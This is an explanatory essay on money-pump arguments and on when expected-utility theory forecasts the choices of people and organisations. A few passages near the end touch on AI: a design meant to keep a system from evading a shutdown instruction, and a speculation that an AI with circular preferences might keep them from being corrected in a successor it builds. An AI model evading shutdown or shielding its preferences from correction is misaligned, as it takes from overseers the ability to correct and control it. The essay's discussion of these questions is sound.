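Someone draws a ticket and announces only that it is one of the last eleven. The manager's chance of 5 million has risen to 10/11, or about 91%. She would rather have 1 million for sure, so she pays another 1,000 to swap back.

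| Ticket drawn | If she never trades | If she trades |
|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | Nothing | A loss of 1,000 |
| 90–100 | 1 million | 1 million less 2,000 |

She does worse whichever ticket comes up. Philosophers call this a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) counts a money pump as successful only if the victim pays for something she could have kept for free and knew in advance what decisions she would face.

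The swap back works only if the person prefers a sure million to a 91% chance of 5 million, and someone can give both usual Allais answers without having that preference. If she prefers the 91% chance, the dealer can reverse the trades. He starts her with the riskier option from Allais's first question, charges her to swap it for the sure million, and charges her again to swap back once she knows that the ticket is among the last eleven. Only someone indifferent between the sure million and the 91% chance escapes both versions.

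A dealer can exploit the common ratio effect without relying on any extra preference. Someone who shows the effect will pay to swap a 25% chance of $3,000 for a 20% chance of $4,000. If the dealer then reveals that the original 25% chance would have won, she holds an 80% chance of $4,000 and will pay to swap it for a certain $3,000. Prospect theory with its 1992 parameters predicts that she would accept both swaps at $20 each. Compared with keeping the original gamble, she would lose $20 three quarters of the time and $40 otherwise, an average of $25.

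These losses stop when the lottery ends, so the dealer needs a new lottery for each round. Circular preferences are more dangerous because the dealer can repeat the same trades. Gustafsson imagines a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. A dean charges him $20 for each of three swaps, after which he has his original contract back and is $60 poorer.

### Choosers who see the trades coming

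If the manager knows about both offers in advance, she can work backwards. She knows that after the first swap she would pay to swap back, leaving her with her original chance and less money, so she refuses the first swap.

Gustafsson adapts an argument by Raiffa into a money pump that works even on someone with this foresight. A coin toss decides which lottery the manager holds, and she knows what the dealer will offer her for 2,000 after the toss.

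| | Her lottery | The dealer's offer |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 11% chance of 1 million | 10% chance of 5 million |
| Tails | 10% chance of 5 million, 89% chance of 1 million | 1 million for sure |

She will accept either offer, because each is the usual Allais choice and the fee is small. Judged from before the toss, however, the trades gain her nothing. If she never trades, she has a 5% chance of 5 million and a 50% chance of 1 million. If she trades whatever the result, she has the same chances and 2,000 less.

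Before the toss, the dealer offers to cancel both later offers for 1,000. She expects to lose 2,000 otherwise, so she pays. She ends with the lottery she started with, less 1,000, though she could have kept the lottery for free by refusing every offer.

The same trick works on someone who makes the Ellsberg choices. She holds a bet that wins on red or yellow if a coin lands heads, and on black if it lands tails. After heads, the dealer offers to swap her bet for one on black or yellow, and after tails, for one on red. Before the toss, she has a 50% chance of winning whatever the colour of the ball, with or without the trades. She will still want to trade once the coin has landed, so she pays beforehand to prevent the trade.

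### Choosers who keep to a plan

The manager can escape the coin trick by deciding before the toss to refuse every offer and then keeping to that decision. Edward McClennen called this resolute choice in 1990. The online essay *On The Independence Axiom* defends it using a result that Peter Hammond published in 1988. Hammond showed that a person must satisfy independence if she always carries out her plans and, at each point, considers only what can still happen. A resolute chooser gives up the second condition. After heads, she refuses a trade she would otherwise want, because it belongs to a plan that, judged before the toss, gained her nothing.

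In a comment on the essay, the philosopher Elliott Thornley summarises Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice. If the manager refuses the trade, either she acts against her preferences, which seems irrational, or she has changed her preferences and is no longer defending the original ones. The essayist replies that a chooser can care about the whole plan, in which case her preferences never change.

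A forecaster can leave that dispute open and ask whether the manager will keep to her plan. An organisation can make this easier, for example by signing a contract that forbids later swaps. It can then safely prefer the sure million in one decision and the 10% chance of 5 million in another, so the threat of exploitation gives it no reason to start obeying independence. Forecasts based on expected utility will still be wrong about its choices.

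It is also unclear how often anyone loses money this way. Another commenter on the essay asked whether the Allais choices could be used to money-pump real people, and a brief search found no experiment that had tried. The search was too brief to show that none exists, but the argument that people can be exploited this way relies mainly on hypothetical dealers.

### What the theorems do not prove

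Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem don't establish what happens to people who break the axioms, though some writers claim they show that such people lose. The conclusion that they lose comes from money-pump arguments, which need further assumptions, such as that people ignore options they can no longer reach.

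One defender answered that, by this standard, nobody could talk about impossibility theorems for voting either. Thornley replied that he was using earlier authors' definition of a coherence theorem. Under that definition, the theorem itself must state that violators risk choosing something worse than they could have had. He is right about what the theorems prove, but an argument that needs extra assumptions can still be good, so a forecaster has to check whether those assumptions hold for the organisation in question.

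No full money-pump argument supports continuity. Bales describes the closest case, a person who will pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some disaster, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01% chance or any smaller one. Paying is not a certain loss, because the disaster might otherwise have happened. A company that refuses to accept any risk of a fatal accident could violate continuity in this way without giving a dealer a guaranteed profit.

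### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is the other weak point. Suppose an owner cannot rank keeping her firm against selling it for a certain sum, and she sells. The buyer later offers to return the firm for the same sum, after removing some equipment. She can't rank this smaller firm against the money either, so she might accept and end up with a worse version of what she had.

However, she doesn't have to accept. Thornley suggests that she can follow a simple rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. The owner has already given up the firm with its equipment, so she refuses the firm without its equipment. He argues that this rule protects her from every money pump that exploits her incomplete preferences. If she knows the trades in advance and her strict preferences are transitive, the rule also never makes her act against a preference.

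Gustafsson, however, argues that rationality requires completeness, and Bales suspects that the exploitation argument succeeds if the aim is only to model behaviour, though he doesn't develop the point. Under Thornley's rule, two owners with the same preferences and the same current offers may choose differently because they turned down different things in the past, so a forecaster needs a record of earlier offers.

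*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that a person who has to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to a system that learns from her choices, since she may choose differently each time. A forecaster who let her answer "I can't compare these" would avoid mistaking a gap in her preferences for random variation in her choices.

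Benavoli and colleagues also give a reason why careful developers might deliberately build AI systems that violate the axioms. They want a system that never evades an instruction to shut down, however much useful work it could do by staying on. Their solution gives the instruction absolute priority over the work, which violates continuity. They also argue that an AI assistant should allow for incomplete preferences in the people it serves.

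### How strong the pressure is

A dealer can exploit the manager only if he knows her preferences, wants to exploit them and can offer her the right trades. Bales adds that real exploiters usually have easier methods, such as fraud, threats or better information. These methods work just as well on people who obey every axiom.

Obeying the axioms also has drawbacks. The time developers spend making a system's preferences consistent could go into teaching it about financial markets, which might protect it better than consistency would. Calculating expected utility over very detailed descriptions of the world takes more computation than any real system has. An AI system with circular preferences might have reason not to correct them in a successor it designs, because the successor would have to lack one of those preferences and might spend resources on things that don't serve the original system's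 preferences.

Competition may sometimes put only weak pressure on organisations to obey the axioms. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many still decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Bales infers that these cycles do little harm in practice or that the benefits of majority voting outweigh the harm. He also cites a finding that many animals come closer to obeying the axioms than people do, which makes it less obvious that greater intelligence brings greater consistency.

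Many violations also cost little, because the common ratio effect mostly appears when the options have similar average payoffs. Someone who takes $3,000 instead of an 80% chance of $4,000 gives up $200 on average. A competitor who avoids this mistake gains little unless the choice comes up often.

Competition can even ruin a firm that obeys every axiom. Suppose a venture multiplies whatever a firm invests by 1.8 or by 0.4 each year, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.1, so a firm whose utility is proportional to money will invest everything it has every year. But a good year and a bad year leave it with 1.8 × 0.4 = 0.72 of its money. After ten of each, it has less than 4% left. A rival that keeps its money in the bank will probably outlast it, whether or not the rival's other choices satisfy independence.

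A firm whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth would invest only about a fifth of its money in the venture each year, and would tend to grow. *On The Independence Axiom* treats maximising long-run growth as an alternative to expected utility. One commenter objected that someone with logarithmic utility also maximises long-run growth when gains compound, and still satisfies independence. The author replied that maximising growth and having logarithmic utility lead to different choices when gains add up instead of compounding. The commenter's point suggests that, where gains compound, competition selects for a particular attitude to risk more than for obeying the axioms.

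Bales accepts a weaker claim, that pressure pushes AI systems closer to expected utility, especially in situations they meet often and where exploitation is a serious danger. The organisations most likely to face such pressure are those that offer prices to the public. If a bookmaker's prices for a bet and its opposite add up to less than the prize, customers can buy both for a certain profit, so the bookmaker will soon have to change them. A board that values the bets the same way but never offers to sell them doesn't face this pressure.

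### The dispute over the best model

Researchers also disagree about whether expected utility is the right starting point for powerful agents. In the comments on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (Raemon, 2025), a post about building AI systems that accept correction, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argued that the axioms describe people, states, corporations and language models poorly. He asked why animals fit the theory so badly if it is so good and evolution optimised them so heavily. Part of his answer was that the theory ignores the resources that thinking uses.

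As a better example, he suggested information-theoretic bounded rationality. In its usual form, a chooser picks the probabilities p(x) of taking each option x to maximise

Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log(p(x)/p₀(x)).

U(x) is the option's expected utility, p₀(x) is the probability of choosing it from habit, and β is higher when thinking takes less effort. The second sum measures how far she departs from habit. The best probabilities are proportional to p₀(x)e^(βU(x)).

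For example, suppose a purchasing manager renews with her current supplier 80% of the time from habit, and a new supplier would be better by 1 unit of utility. If β = 1, the odds of renewing are 4 to 2.7, a probability of about 60%. If β = 3, they are 4 to 20, or about 17%. She comes closer to maximising expected utility as β rises, which means that thinking takes less effort.

This alternative is less radical than the argument around it suggests. With two options and no habit favouring one of them, it is the same as the logistic rule for choice noise, with d equal to β times the difference in expected utility, so it also cannot explain the common consequence effect. Kulveit said that the model was still quite like von Neumann and Morgenstern's and probably not the final answer. It is useful in practice because forecasters who use it have to find out what the organisation did last time and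 how much effort it will put into the decision.

A participant who took the opposing view argued that the theorems are still the best available model of rational agents. The participant compared them to Newton's theory of gravity, whose known flaws don't justify rejecting whichever of its predictions you choose. Another participant replied that we know where Newton's theory fails, but have no similarly simple rules for when the theorems fail to describe people. This is a good reason to check for known violations of the axioms before using the theorems, but it doesn't show that another model would predict better.

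Obedience to the axioms could also be partly self-fulfilling. *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* offers a guess that people and AI systems that treat maximising expected utility as an ideal may get better at it, and that other patterns might reinforce themselves in the same way. If the guess is right, a company that trains its analysts in decision theory should become easier to predict using that theory.

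The theory also needs some limit on what counts as an outcome. Bales describes someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. Her preferences look circular, but they aren't if she wanted a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two. If we can redescribe outcomes freely enough, any behaviour fits expected utility and the theory predicts nothing. To prevent this, Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. More simply, a forecaster can list the outcomes that matter, such as profit and jobs, before seeing the choice.

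### When to use expected utility

Five conditions should make expected utility a better forecast.

| Condition | Why it should help | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent repetition | Good and bad luck average out | Mathematical in special cases; evidence from experienced traders is mixed |
| Quick feedback | People can see and correct mistakes | Mostly conjecture |
| Known odds | The Ellsberg pattern cannot arise | Strong for ambiguity, but the Allais patterns remain |
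| A single owner of the decision | Nobody has to combine conflicting views | Mathematical, but the owner may break the axioms herself |
| A formal rule that people follow | The forecaster can apply the rule directly | Certain if the rule maximises expected utility; otherwise conjecture |

*On The Independence Axiom* describes a 2009 result by Stuart Armstrong that gives mathematical support for the effect of repetition. If a chooser faces many independent gambles whose gains add up and whose variation is limited, then, unless she likes risk, she should come to judge them by their averages even if she doesn't accept the independence axiom. She has to consider the gambles together, so the result doesn't apply to a manager who judges each project on its own. It also doesn't cover gains that compound.

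Feedback can also make people's choices fit the theory less well. The Chicago traders took less risk when they saw their results more often, so a monthly review might make a manager more cautious instead of more consistent. Feedback is most likely to help when it shows what the rejected option would have produced and when one unlucky result doesn't threaten anyone's job.

Not every formal rule makes an organisation obey the axioms, and majority voting may not. Choosing the project with the highest probability-weighted profit does satisfy them, provided that staff don't adjust the probabilities to get the answer they want. To check whether a firm follows this rule, a forecaster can apply it to the firm's last twenty decisions, using the estimates that staff wrote down beforehand, and count how often it picks the project the firm chose.

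An insurer that uses one formula to set thousands of car premiums from its own claims records comes close to meeting all five conditions, while a board considering its first merger may meet none of them.
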